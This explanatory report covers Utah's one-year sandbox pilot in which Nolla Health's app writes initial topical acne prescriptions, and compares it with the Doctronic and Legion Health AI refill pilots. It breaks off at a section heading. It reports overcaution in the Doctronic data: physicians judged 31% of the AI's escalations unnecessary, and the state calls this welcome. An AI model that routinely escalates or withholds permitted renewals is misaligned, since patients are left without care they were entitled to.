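# Utah's pilot of AI-written acne prescriptions by Nolla Health

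## What Utah approved in October 2026

Since October 2026, adults in Utah with mild or moderate acne have been able to get their first prescription for an acne drug from software. Nolla Health, a startup with its US headquarters in New York City, makes the software, which runs in a phone app called Nolla Derm. The patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face with the phone. The software then assesses the acne, picks a treatment from a closed list of drugs and writes the prescription. Utah allows this as a one-year pilot, under a contract that adjusts how the state's medical practice rules apply to this one product.

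In Utah's earlier pilots, AI could only renew prescriptions, after a human clinician had diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug. Nolla's software diagnoses the patient and chooses the drug itself.

### The announcement

The state and the company both announced the pilot on Monday, 5 October 2026. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) includes a photograph of Zach Boyd, director of Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy ("the Office"), explaining the state's plans at a news conference that day.

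The Utah Department of Commerce, which includes the Office, announced the acne pilot in a release as part of a larger package: a new health-care branch of the state's "Pro-Human AI Initiative", a batch of new pilots and a partnership with outside evaluators. On local television, Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, listed acne care alongside prescription renewals and postpartum physical therapy. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, counted three new pilots: Nolla's; August AI, an app that will renew prescriptions; and Expect Fitness, an online program of pelvic floor therapy. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reported that the latter two had not begun by 8 October, so Nolla's was the only one of the three that had patients.

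In its own announcement, a blog post, Nolla invited Utah residents aged 18 and over to download the app and start at a discounted $4.99 a month, with no office visit, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). Nolla also claimed that no other state regulator had yet authorized an AI to issue initial prescriptions. ABC News mistakenly called Nolla a Utah company. In a release about its American launch, Nolla Health (2025) described itself as a Norwegian startup with a US base in New York City.

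The best source on the medical limits, other than the contract, is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. According to the Office, Nolla may diagnose and treat only "low-acuity acne", and only with topical drugs from a pre-approved list. The AI may not order any oral drug, and it must turn away or hand to a human anyone who is under 18 or has severe acne. For the first 100 patients, two Utah-licensed physicians must approve every prescription before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, a physician reviews every case after the fact. In the last stage, physicians check a monthly sample of at least 10%.

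The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* has three other parties. They are the Division of Professional Licensing ("the Division"), which licenses the state's physicians, and Magic Health, Inc. and its subsidiary Magic Health Services, LLC, which together do business as Nolla Health. The agreement's third section grants "regulatory mitigation only" and disclaims any state endorsement or approval of the way Nolla uses AI. Nolla may publicize the pilot and state facts about it, but its advertising may not imply that Utah vouches for the product. Much of the coverage still described Utah as approving the AI, including Bruce (2026), *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, and ASCO AI in Oncology, which wrote of "regulatory approval".

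Utah approved a test that covers one named company, one product and one set of tasks, and the Office can end it at any time for any reason. In *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Boyd told KSL, a Salt Lake City broadcaster, that the state can let a company operate outside the normal regulations "for a little while" and see whether the result is beneficial. He cited long waits, high prices and a shortage of health workers as reasons to try.

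### When the year began

The pilot lasts twelve months. Under the agreement, the term begins once all parties have signed, Nolla has made the AI available to customers, and Nolla has delivered written notice to the Office that the AI is available.

KSL reported that Nolla began its one-year pilot on Monday, 5 October 2026. ASCO AI in Oncology reported a September launch but gave the pilot's end date as 5 October 2027. A one-year pilot ending that day would have started in October, so this report uses KSL's date.

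The parties may have signed the agreement in September. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* allows an agreement to take effect at signing or on a later date, so the pilot could have launched some weeks after signing. This is an inference from the dates, and the September date in ASCO's article could also be a mistake.

The Office may grant a company up to two twelve-month extensions, but only if the company requests them. Nolla's pilot could therefore run until October 2029 at the latest.

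### Who may prescribe, and where software runs into a licensing rule

In the United States, a pharmacy may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of someone legally allowed to prescribe. Physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants may prescribe in every state, though the terms for the latter two vary by state. Dentists and podiatrists may prescribe within their own fields. States license all of these professions. There is no national license to practice medicine, so a doctor in Nevada generally needs Utah's permission before treating patients in Utah.

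The federal government regulates the products. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a drug and whether buyers need a prescription for it. It also oversees medical devices, which can include software. In *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, about Utah's first refill pilot, the law firm Dinsmore likewise wrote that state law governs the practice of medicine, while the FDA regulates devices that companies market to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Boyd described the state's role to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) as "our scope of practice and our professional practice laws". Scope-of-practice laws determine which tasks each licensed profession may perform.

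Nolla's software lands squarely in the state's half. To look at a face, decide that the spots on it are acne and order tretinoin for them is to practice medicine, and a person who did it without a license would be breaking Utah law. Software has no way to get that license. The whole system assumes a human being with a degree and a passed exam, whom a board can discipline. The think tank behind Foundation for American Innovation's *Learning from Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox* states the obstacle bluntly: Utah law ordinarily requires a doctor to issue prescriptions. (This is shorthand, since nurse practitioners and physician assistants prescribe in Utah too, but they are also licensed humans.)

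A company in this position can have a clinician decide every case, as ordinary telehealth firms do, or ask the state to adjust the rule. Nolla asked the state. Because the rule is a licensing rule, the Office could not approve the request alone. The Division, which enforces Utah's licensing laws, also had to agree and is a party to the contract. For the earlier refill pilot, Dinsmore lists exceptions to four sets of state rules, on licensure, scope of practice, professional conduct and telehealth prescribing.

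The software is not a licensed prescriber. According to the Office's FAQ, every prescription is still issued under the license and identifying number of a Utah physician, who is the prescriber of record. The pilot changes whether a physician has to review the case before the patient gets the drug. In the first stage, which covers the first 100 patients, each case still needs two physician reviews beforehand, so the arrangement is close to ordinary telehealth with very thorough software assistance. The adjusted rule starts to make a practical difference in the second stage.

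Utah can relax only its own rules. The agreement leaves Nolla subject to every federal, state and local law that it does not expressly waive or modify, and makes the company responsible for any permit it needs from another agency. The Office maintains that its pilots do not interfere with the FDA's authority over drugs, software and devices. Even if that is correct, it does not establish what the FDA's rules require of Nolla. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, raised three questions with ASCO AI in Oncology that a contract with a state agency cannot settle: whether the software is a medical device; if it is, whether it needed FDA review before the pilot started and received it; and whether federal law allows an AI tool to prescribe at all, or only a licensed human.

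### First prescriptions and renewals

Utah had already permitted AI prescriptions by January 2026. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) covered the startup Doctronic, whose AI refills prescriptions for around 190 common drugs for people with chronic conditions. Doctronic's patients still have to visit a doctor for anything new, as the Foundation for American Innovation points out. In all of Utah's refill pilots, the AI may only repeat what a licensed physician has ordered, and may not change the dose or how often the patient takes the drug.

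An initial prescription is the first order for a drug to treat a patient's condition. Because Nolla's pilot involves initial prescriptions, the Office puts it in a separate class called "care pathway" pilots. In these pilots, an AI evaluates a patient who arrives with a complaint, grades the condition by a fixed protocol and recommends a treatment.

The two jobs require different things of the software. When a patient wants a renewal, a clinician has already examined them, made a diagnosis and chosen a drug and dose. The patient has also been taking the drug, so there has been time for a bad choice to become apparent. The AI has to confirm that the request matches the record and check for important changes, such as a new symptom, a pregnancy or a second drug that interacts badly with the first. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*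 page calls such renewals "safe, routine requests".

A first prescription comes without that history. The software has to determine whether the patient has acne, which can look much like rosacea or infected hair follicles in a photograph. Then it has to judge how severe the acne is, choose among several drugs, and find out whether the patient has a reason to avoid any of them. Some of that information can only come from the patient, who may not know that it matters. The Office says in its FAQ that starting a treatment "carries higher clinical responsibility" than continuing one, and the state keeps the scope of these pilots narrower as a result.

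Nolla's pilot is not necessarily more dangerous than Doctronic's, because the harm from a mistake depends on the drug as well as on the decision. Doctronic's list once included flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can cause dangerous rhythms in the wrong patient, though the state has since removed it. A wrong renewal of flecainide could kill someone, while the wrong acne cream will usually cause sore skin and waste a few months. The Office says it becomes less willing to test an AI as the harm from a wrong answer gets greater and harder to undo. By that rule, it is reasonable to let an AI make a harder decision when the drugs are milder.

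Patients in the pilot can get both their first acne prescription and refills through Nolla's app, ASCO AI in Oncology reports.

### Acne and its usual treatment

Acne starts when oil and dead skin cells plug hair follicles, the pores of the skin. A plugged follicle appears as a blackhead or a whitehead. If bacteria multiply behind the plug and the skin becomes inflamed, a red bump or a pus-filled pimple forms. Severe acne causes deep, painful lumps that often leave scars. Acne is most common in teenagers, but many adults have it too.

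Doctors choose acne treatments largely by severity. For mild and moderate acne, they usually start with topical drugs, which are creams, gels and lotions spread on the skin. Little of a topical drug reaches the rest of the body. Benzoyl peroxide, which is sold without a prescription, kills bacteria. Tretinoin is a retinoid, a relative of vitamin A that keeps follicles from plugging. Clindamycin is an antibiotic, and azelaic acid acts against both bacteria and plugs. All of these drugs take weeks to work, and they commonly dry or irritate the skin, especially retinoids. When topical drugs fail or the acne is severe, doctors turn to pills: antibiotics, hormonal drugs for some women, and isotretinoin, still widely known by its old brand name, Accutane. Isotretinoin is very effective but causes severe birth defects if a patient takes it while pregnant, so American prescribers and pharmacies handle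 it under a federal safety program.

Nolla's AI may prescribe only topical drugs, and the Office gives tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid as examples. Zaid Fadul, a physician and Nolla's chief medical advisor, told KSL that the company picked acne because topical prescriptions deal with it "quite well", and the company's blog post called the condition well understood and low risk. That is reasonable for mild acne in adults. The age limit excludes teenagers, who make up a large share of acne patients, and Fadul said he hopes the program can one day take patients from the age of 13.

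## How Utah law lets a company test AI under an adjusted rule

Nolla's pilot operates under a short state law, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), which makes up chapter 72 of Title 13 of the Utah Code. The Act created the Office, which opened in July 2024 according to Government Technology's *Utah Looks to AI to Make Prescription Renewals More Efficient*. It also set up a program in which companies test AI products under state supervision. The program's legal name is the Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory, but the Office calls it the sandbox.

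Under section 13-72-301, the sandbox is meant to produce advice for lawmakers as well as working products. The Office must study the risks and benefits of AI, work with companies to find out whether current or proposed rules are effective, and recommend legislation. Before 30 November each year, it reports to a legislative committee on its agreements and their outcomes. *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* (Banta, 2026) called this a "learn-as-it-goes" approach.

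Under the chapter, a company in any field, not just medicine, can apply if a Utah rule stands in its way. The Office says its pilots are concentrated in health care because medicine is heavily regulated and because AI tools can now do things that the people who wrote the old rules did not have in mind.

The Utah Legislature rewrote much of the chapter in 2026. Its *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), in force since 6 May 2026, moved sections 302, 303 and 305 to 401, 402 and 403. Nolla's agreement cites the new numbers, but the contract for Doctronic's refill pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), cites the old ones. The Doctronic contract was signed in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title.

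The amendments also changed what the Office can offer. The 2024 text defined regulatory mitigation mostly in terms of penalties: when a company might owe restitution, how long it had to fix a violation, and how far the state would reduce its fines. A catch-all allowed "other terms" suited to the technology. The current definition begins with permission to use AI "despite a law or rule that might impede or interfere with" that use. Doctronic started under the catch-all, but the statute now expressly allows agreements like Nolla's, which gives Nolla a firmer legal basis for letting software do a physician's work.

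### What the statute requires

The Division co-signs because section 13-72-401 requires the head of the agency that regulates the company's field to be a party to every regulatory mitigation agreement. If the Office alone promised Nolla that software could prescribe, the Division could still open a case for unlicensed practice under Title 58, Utah's licensing code. An agreement can only change how the rule applies to one company for a limited time.

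Each agreement must specify limits on the scope of use, the safeguards, the relief granted, the disclosures the company owes consumers, and the reporting that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy will use for its audits. The Office's plain-language guide, *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*, adds that every agreement must state how many people can use the product, who they are and where. That requirement matches the 2024 text of the law. Since the amendments, an agreement "may include" limits on the number of users and the area, so a contract without a cap on patients would be lawful.

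An applicant must meet five requirements in section 13-72-402. It must have the expertise to run the product responsibly or supervise its use, and enough money to meet its obligations during the test. It also needs an effective plan to monitor and minimize the risks. The scale, scope and length of the test must be in proportion to those risks. The product must offer "potential substantial consumer benefits that may outweigh" the risks of relaxed enforcement.

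The last test is weak as written, because the words "potential" and "may" allow a product whose benefits are only possible. In its guide, the Office describes a stricter test, in which the likely benefits must outweigh the risks. The Office may well hold applicants to that test, but the statute does not require it to.

Section 13-72-403 caps the first demonstration period at 12 months. A company can request up to two extensions, each at least 30 days before its current period ends, and the Office must answer before that period expires. With a start on 5 October 2026, Nolla would have to request its first extension by early September 2027. Once the extensions run out, Nolla would have to go back to having a clinician decide every case, unless the general rule has changed.

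The Office can end an agreement at will under section 13-72-401, which gives the company no "expectation of a property right or license" to take part. American courts generally treat a professional license as a form of property, so a state usually has to give a physician notice and a hearing before revoking one. A sandbox company has no such property claim, and the Office can remove it immediately if it breaks the law or its agreement. The ordinary civil and criminal penalties also apply to those violations.

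### From a first conversation to a signature

The Office publishes an eight-step application process for AI in health care:

1. The Office or the company gets in touch, and they talk informally about the product and the rules it might run into.
2. The company submits a short proposal of 2 to 10 pages. It introduces the product, names the relief it wants and explains how Utah residents would benefit. The Office scores the proposal against a published rubric.
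3. They meet to discuss the short proposal, and the Office brings in the government agencies concerned.
4. The company writes an extended proposal, typically 20 to 50 pages, on the product's clinical scope, its technical basis, the rollout and the handling of risks. The Office reads it first and then sends it to outside reviewers with clinical, technical and public health experience.
5. They meet again to go through the reviewers' findings, and the Office may ask for revisions.
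6. The company demonstrates the product or provides a test version. It also hands over its customer agreement, privacy policy and insurance policy.
7. The Office and the company negotiate the relief and settle the text of the contract.
8. The parties sign.

The rubric is a guide for reviewers, and a company can pass without a "yes" to every relevant question. The Office generally accepts a concrete commitment to build a safeguard later, and it will also consider an explanation of why a safeguard would be infeasible or useless for the product. This is sensible for a program that takes in unfinished products, but it means a reviewer may be judging a protection that does not exist yet.

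The order of the steps has a similar weakness. The outside clinicians review the extended proposal in step 4, but the company does not have to show its product until step 6, when the Office's own staff try to make it fail (known as red-teaming). For consumer apps, the Office prefers a test version to a live demonstration because its staff can then probe the software at their own pace. The clinicians, however, assess only a description of the software, and they can learn little from even a well-written protocol about how often the app correctly tells acne from rosacea in a phone scan.

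### Who checks the medicine

For clinical products, the Office and the Division describe four stages of vetting that run alongside the eight steps. The Office first works out what the AI would do, which licensing rules the company wants relief from, and how much harm an error could cause. Independent clinicians and an advisory network then assess the plan, followed by a working group of the Medical Licensing Board. The company revises its proposal in response to all of these reviewers, usually several times.

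The advisory network is a group of people the Office consults on health-care AI. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the licensing board, gives a partial list of twelve members. They include Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford University; Adam Bress, a pharmacist and professor at the University of Utah; Jennifer Dailey-Provost, a Democratic leader in the Utah House; and a partner at SpringTide Ventures, an investment firm. None of the twelve has a title that suggests dermatology. The directors of the Office and the Division wrote to the board that they also consult practicing specialists in the field of each health-care application (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). If they did so for Nolla, they consulted at least one dermatologist about the proposal.

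The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the Division on physicians, complained that it heard of Doctronic's agreement only after the system was live. The directors responded by inviting it to comment on proposals still under review. Its AI working group now meets regularly with the Office to discuss proposals and suggest specialists. This is a real improvement, but the Division's director signs the agreement, and nothing in the published process lets the board block one.

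The workload is also heavy. In the slides, the Office asked the board to help evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals. If half reached the extended stage, the reviewers would have several hundred pages to read on top of their ordinary jobs.

Revisions may change which patients a company can accept, the limits of the AI's authority, when it must hand over an emergency and which drugs it may order. The state publishes only the final version of a proposal, so outsiders cannot easily tell which of Nolla's limits the reviewers demanded and which Nolla offered from the start. The Office says that "moving forward," third-party evaluators will also vet new proposals on clinical and technical grounds. That wording suggests that Nolla's proposal did not get this extra check before signing.

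### The two schedules

A finished agreement has a main body and two attachments. Schedule A sets out the relief, meaning which rules the state will adjust for the company and how. Schedule B is the company's extended proposal with its trade secrets removed.

Schedule B makes Nolla's application binding. Under section 5 of the agreement, the company must follow the methods and safety protocols in its proposal and may not use the relief for any product or service outside it. Nolla could not, for example, add eczema treatment or an acne pill to the app and count on the same protection. All parties must sign any changes to the proposal.

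That last term is better for Nolla than the one Doctronic got. In Doctronic's contract, the Office's director can amend the proposal in writing after consulting the Division, and Doctronic must follow "any other safeguards prescribed by the Office". Nolla has to follow additional safeguards only if they are in the agreement. So if the early cases reveal a problem that the protocol does not cover, the Office cannot impose a new limit on its own. It has to persuade Nolla or threaten to end the pilot. The threat is strong because termination requires no reason, but ending the pilot would be excessive for a change as small as removing one cream from a list.

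In Schedule A, the Office can cap penalties, grant time to correct a violation, promise not to pursue a company that keeps to agreed standards, or exempt it from a rule. In December 2024 the makers of ElizaChat, an app for teenagers' mental wellness, got 30 days to fix any case in which the app provided therapy that requires a license, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*. A correction period suits an app that may break a rule by accident, but it would do little for software designed to prescribe, because every prescription would be a new violation.

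Doctronic needed something closer to an exemption, and its Schedule A is the nearest precedent for Nolla's pilot. Schedule A lets the AI send renewal authorizations to Utah pharmacists. The Division, which is responsible for prosecuting unlicensed practice, agrees to "forgo any enforcement action" for unlicensed practice over these renewals, as long as the company keeps to the contract.

The schedule then covers telehealth law, which governs care that a clinician provides remotely. Doctronic's AI must meet most of a telehealth provider's duties, but the state counts it as compliant with some of them, such as documenting the patient's history and symptoms, if it follows the workflow in Schedule B. The AI also does not have to create medical records or make them available to the patient.

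The most consequential clause concerns the human clinicians. Doctronic's renewals go out under the name of a licensed prescriber, who could normally face discipline for putting their name to a decision they never made. The Division agreed not to enforce a list of rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against such a clinician, provided that they act solely as the named prescriber and do not deal directly with patients or other health-care providers. (The list twice misprints Title 58 as Title 59, including in the citation of the rules for physicians.)

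This is hard to reconcile with the Office's statement in its FAQ that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals "are untouched" in every clinical agreement. In Doctronic's case the standards still exist, but the Division has promised not to apply them to the person whose name is on the prescription. The contract takes precedence over the FAQ, so the assurance is too broad. The Office also simplifies when it writes in its guide that an agreement adjusts "one specific rule", since Doctronic's affects about a dozen provisions.

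These terms do not automatically apply to Nolla, whose relief depends on its own Schedule A. That schedule has to cover more than Doctronic's in at least one way, because Doctronic's is expressly limited to renewals. The Division's signature suggests that the main rules at issue are the licensing laws in Title 58. The body of Nolla's agreement limits the relief to services "solely as outlined in the Proposal" but does not identify the waived provisions by number.

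### What "Utah approved" can mean

The clause in Nolla's agreement that rules out any "endorsement or approval" repeats section 13-72-401 almost word for word. The next subsection frees the state from responsibility for claims and losses arising from a company's participation in the sandbox. Without these provisions, a patient with a burned face could argue that Utah had vouched for the app, and a company could use the state's name in its advertisements.

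When the FDA approves a new drug, it has concluded from clinical trials that the drug is safe and effective for a stated use. The Office draws no such conclusion about software. It describes an agreement as a decision that a use "is worth studying under supervision", on stated conditions and for a limited time. Boyd similarly told Managed Healthcare Executive that the Office had authorized the Doctronic pilot because the proposal was "really interesting", both as a public health problem and as a way to use the health-care workforce efficiently.

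The state has not kept to this distinction carefully. On its page about Doctronic, the Office announces that it "has approved a new pilot program", and a question in its FAQ refers to "Utah-approved pilots". Reporters have understandably picked up the word, and Deseret News (2026) wrote that the Office had approved the renewal service itself.

"Utah approved the pilot" is a fair description, because two agencies reviewed a plan, demanded changes and signed a contract that the test needed to go ahead. That involved some judgment about safety, which the Office calls "the entry price" of the sandbox. But saying that Utah approved the AI suggests that someone has already established how well it works, which is what the pilot is meant to find out.

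### A contract in place of a general rule

Utah's legislature could instead have passed a statute on prescribing software, or the Division could have tried to write a rule within its powers. Either would have applied to every company that met its terms.

The case for a contract is that nobody yet knows what such a rule should contain. A regulator writing one today would have little evidence for choosing how many cases physicians should check and what rate of disagreement is acceptable. In a contract, the Office can set those numbers for one product and a small group of patients, then observe the results. It can also specify details that would look odd in a statute, down to the individual creams. A mistake is easy to undo because the relief applies to one company and expires automatically.

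The Office can also fix problems from one contract to the next, whereas fixing a statute would have to wait for a legislative session. In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) pointed out that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for its system. Nolla's later agreement bars the company from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs.

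The eight steps toward an individual agreement do not include a public comment period. When a Utah agency makes an ordinary administrative rule, it must first publish a draft and take comments. The Office used this kind of rulemaking for the sandbox itself, and the Utah Administrative Code's *Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory Program* has sections on applications, participation and extensions. For an individual agreement, the Office chooses the outside reviewers, and the final proposal appears on its website together with the contract. Utah's dermatologists, pharmacists and acne patients could therefore object to Nolla's terms only after those terms were settled, unless they were present at the discussions. The licensing boards' minutes are public, which makes the process slightly more open.

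A contract also sets no standard for other companies. If a second company came to Utah with an acne app, it would negotiate its own drug list, review stages and benchmarks. The existing agreements already differ on matters unrelated to medicine. Doctronic, unlike Nolla, may not mention its agreement in advertising without the Office's written consent. It also may not use patients' data for advertising or other commercial purposes, even after removing their names. Nolla may not sell or transfer patients' data, with a few exceptions, but it may show patients advertisements if it labels them and discloses its business ties. Some of these differences come from learning from experience, though others may just reflect what each company asked for.

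Eric Bressman, a physician and researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, made a broader objection. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), he compared Utah's approach to American medicine before licensing, when doctors whose training varied widely competed for patients and no one had agreed on what a doctor should know. He wrote that companies now "define their own benchmarks", persuade regulators that these are adequate, and start treating patients while promising to study the results later. He would prefer a national licensing system for AI, with common tests before deployment and monitoring afterwards.

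The Office rejects the first part of that description. It writes in its FAQ that a company may propose benchmarks, but the Office and the regulating agency have to approve them, with advice from the clinical reviewers. Both accounts can be true, because the company writes the first draft and knows its software better than the reviewers and regulators do, which gives it an advantage even when the state makes the final decision. An outside standard would remove much of that advantage. Bressman is right that Utah has none, but no national body had one ready for Utah to adopt, and waiting for one would have meant going without the pilot and its data.

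Utah will decide whether the data lead to a common standard. In its slides for the board, the Office lists four long-term approaches it is studying. One would keep AI under a collaborating physician. Another would license it much like a doctor, after an FDA evaluation and a "digital residency" under state monitoring. The third would rely on structured clinical trials, and the fourth on oversight throughout an AI model's life. Each would need a general rule. A company's annual report, due by the end of the eleventh month, may include a request for a change in the law, so Nolla can make its case to the Office for a permanent rule by September 2027.

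## The earlier pilots in which AI renewed prescriptions

Doctronic, the company in Utah's first refill pilot, runs a free medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors for $39. Technology entrepreneur Matt Pavelle and physician Adam Oskowitz founded the company. Its refill service opened to Utah residents in January 2026, nine months before Nolla's app, and is the state's longest-running test of AI that prescribes.

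The service is for people who run out of drugs they take long term. The Utah Department of Commerce said in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) that renewals make up roughly 80% of all medication activity. The state promised to track whether patients got refills on time and kept taking their drugs, along with safety, satisfaction and cost. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare in *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that about 30% of missed medication comes from friction in getting a prescription, but he included people who cannot afford their medicine, and a chatbot does not lower drug prices.

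### From the request to the pharmacy

Patients first confirm that they are in Utah, name the drug and choose a pharmacy in the state. They then upload an ID and a selfie and pay a $4 fee, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026). Under the Office's contract with Doctronic, an outside identity company must verify each patient to a federal standard. This check also keeps one person from opening several accounts to collect extra refills.

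Next, the patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches the ID. It then queries Surescripts, a national network with records of what pharmacies have dispensed. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a Utah-licensed clinician.

The chatbot starts the medical interview only after that. It confirms how the patient takes the drug, what it is for and whether it is working. It asks about side effects, allergies, current symptoms, other drugs and supplements, recent changes in health and any lab tests that the patient should have had. If the answers fit the clinical guidelines, the AI recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they conflict or suggest a complication, it sends the case to a physician.

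Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it back to a Doctronic physician. Patients also get only a limited number of refills before they must see a clinician, in person or by video.

### The drug list and the phases of review

The original list had 192 drugs. Some pose little risk, such as vitamin E and melatonin. Others, including the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, can seriously harm a patient whose condition has changed. The list has no controlled substances or injectable drugs.

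The contract sets three phases of review. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision after the fact. After that they review 5–10% of renewals each month. (Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a 10% sample, but the contract requires a review of every case.)

Under the first version of this plan, Doctronic could have finished the first phase with 250 patients who mostly took blood pressure pills, and then started renewing blood thinners without a prior check. According to the Office's FAQ, each group of drugs now advances separately, once patients have filled 250 prescriptions within that group. The Office must still approve each move to the second phase.

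If the groups follow the contract's nine drug classes, physicians would have to check at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance, 250 per class, before every drug on the list could move to the next stage. Blood thinners and related drugs, a class of only five, would probably be among the last to do so. The change is a large improvement, but 250 cases is still a small number for detecting rare errors. If reviewers found no dangerous renewals among 250, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the standard 95% confidence level.

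Doctronic's published contract lists what the company must measure, such as physicians' agreement with the AI, but sets no figure that it has to reach. The Office therefore has to judge for itself what is good enough, although it writes in its FAQ that a tool "ordinarily" has to meet a numeric agreement rate before it advances.

The state has removed flecainide, the heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital from the list. Butalbital is a barbiturate that Doctronic could renew as part of a combination pill for headaches. Its inclusion was odd, because barbiturates can cause dependence and the Office advertised the program as excluding addictive substances.

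### What the state has reported

The Office published a status update about three months after the service went live, while the pilot was still in its first phase. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had used a published scale for medical risk to grade the cases in which its AI and the supervising clinicians disagreed, and had rated them as no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk.

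This is only partly reassuring. A physician approved every renewal during those months, so the record reflects the work of both the AI and the physician. The company also judged the disagreements itself. Outside testers found potential weaknesses under adversarial use. The Office replied that the pilot's guardrails substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users.

The Office had no robust evidence of benefit. It had agreed with Doctronic to collect the main safety data first and leave most measures of economic and health outcomes for later phases. It did have anecdotal reports that people liked being able to use the service at any hour and in several languages, and that some pharmacists found it convenient.

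TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the more detailed figures that followed in May, covering the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a lab result, for the remaining 9%. They agreed with 69% of the escalations and called the other 31% overly cautious.

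Together, these figures mean the first reviewer agreed with the AI in about 85% of all cases. Most of the disagreements were escalations that the physician considered unnecessary, which is the safer kind of error. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more, but the Office wrote in its data sheet that overcaution was "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

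Fierce Healthcare also reported that either the first or a second physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the recommended renewals, a higher figure. This method favors the AI because the second physician looked only at cases where the first had asked for more information, so a second opinion could only raise the figure. Still, the second physician sided with the AI in about two-thirds of those cases, which suggests that reasonable doctors differ on many of them. In slides for the Medical Board, the State of Utah reported that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other.

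The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. A reviewer can notice a missing lab result more easily than a symptom the chatbot never asked about. Neither article gives the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare called the sample small. The Office has since started an independent review, which should be more informative than any of these percentages if it includes the original conversations and what happened to the patients.

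### Where the 99% figure comes from

When the pilot launched, Deseret News reported Doctronic's claim that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic took that figure from *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*, a study that compared the AI's conclusions with those of board-certified clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, not prescription renewals. Pavelle and Oskowitz co-wrote the study.

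The AI's and the clinician's treatment plans aligned in 99.2% of the 500 cases, but their leading diagnoses matched in only 81%. They named different leading diagnoses in about 95 cases and had conflicting plans in 4, so in at least about 91 cases their diagnoses differed but their treatments were compatible.

That can happen for good reasons, since two viral infections may both be treated with rest and fluids. But it also makes "aligned" a lenient measure, because a high score does not require the right diagnosis. According to the proposal, expert reviewers preferred the AI's work in 36.1% of the cases where the diagnoses differed, so the clinician was not always right.

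Urgent care also differs from renewing long-term drugs. A visit for a sore throat does not test whether the AI would notice that a patient's kidneys have become too weak for their diabetes drug. The pilot's 91% figure is a much better guide to how Doctronic handles renewals, even though the company's own doctors were the judges.

### Legion Health's narrower pilot

Utah signed a second refill agreement, with Legion Health, in the spring, as TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) reported on 8 April. Legion's AI renews only maintenance drugs for mental health, such as SSRI antidepressants. The state justified the pilot by citing a shortage of mental-health providers, which it said leaves up to 500,000 residents without adequate access to care.

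The Office's summary of the Legion agreement lists firmer limits than those on Doctronic. The AI may not renew benzodiazepines, antipsychotics or any controlled substance. It must hand the patient to a human if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or a pregnancy.

Legion's pilot also has targets for how often physicians agree with the AI. A physician reviews the first 250 requests before they reach the pharmacy, and the agreement rate must be above 98%, which allows at most 4 disagreements. Physicians review the next 1,000 after they reach the pharmacy, with a target above 99%, which allows at most 9.

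Doctronic's results would not meet Legion's 98% threshold. Its AI fell well short with the first reviewer, and even the more generous figure was only 97%. This does not prove that Legion's software is better, because the two companies may count disagreements differently and Doctronic covers far more conditions. It does show that what counts as "safe enough to advance" depends heavily on a company's contract.

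The two pilots also cover some of the same drugs. Doctronic's list includes five SSRIs, among them sertraline and fluoxetine, so someone in Utah who takes sertraline could ask either company for a renewal. But only Legion's terms, as the Office summarizes them, list suicidal thoughts as a reason to stop the renewal. Doctronic's contract has broader triggers, such as clinical complexity and signs of a complication from the drug. Doctronic's AI may well escalate a suicidal patient in practice, but the state could have copied Legion's rule into the older contract.

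### The Medical Board's objections

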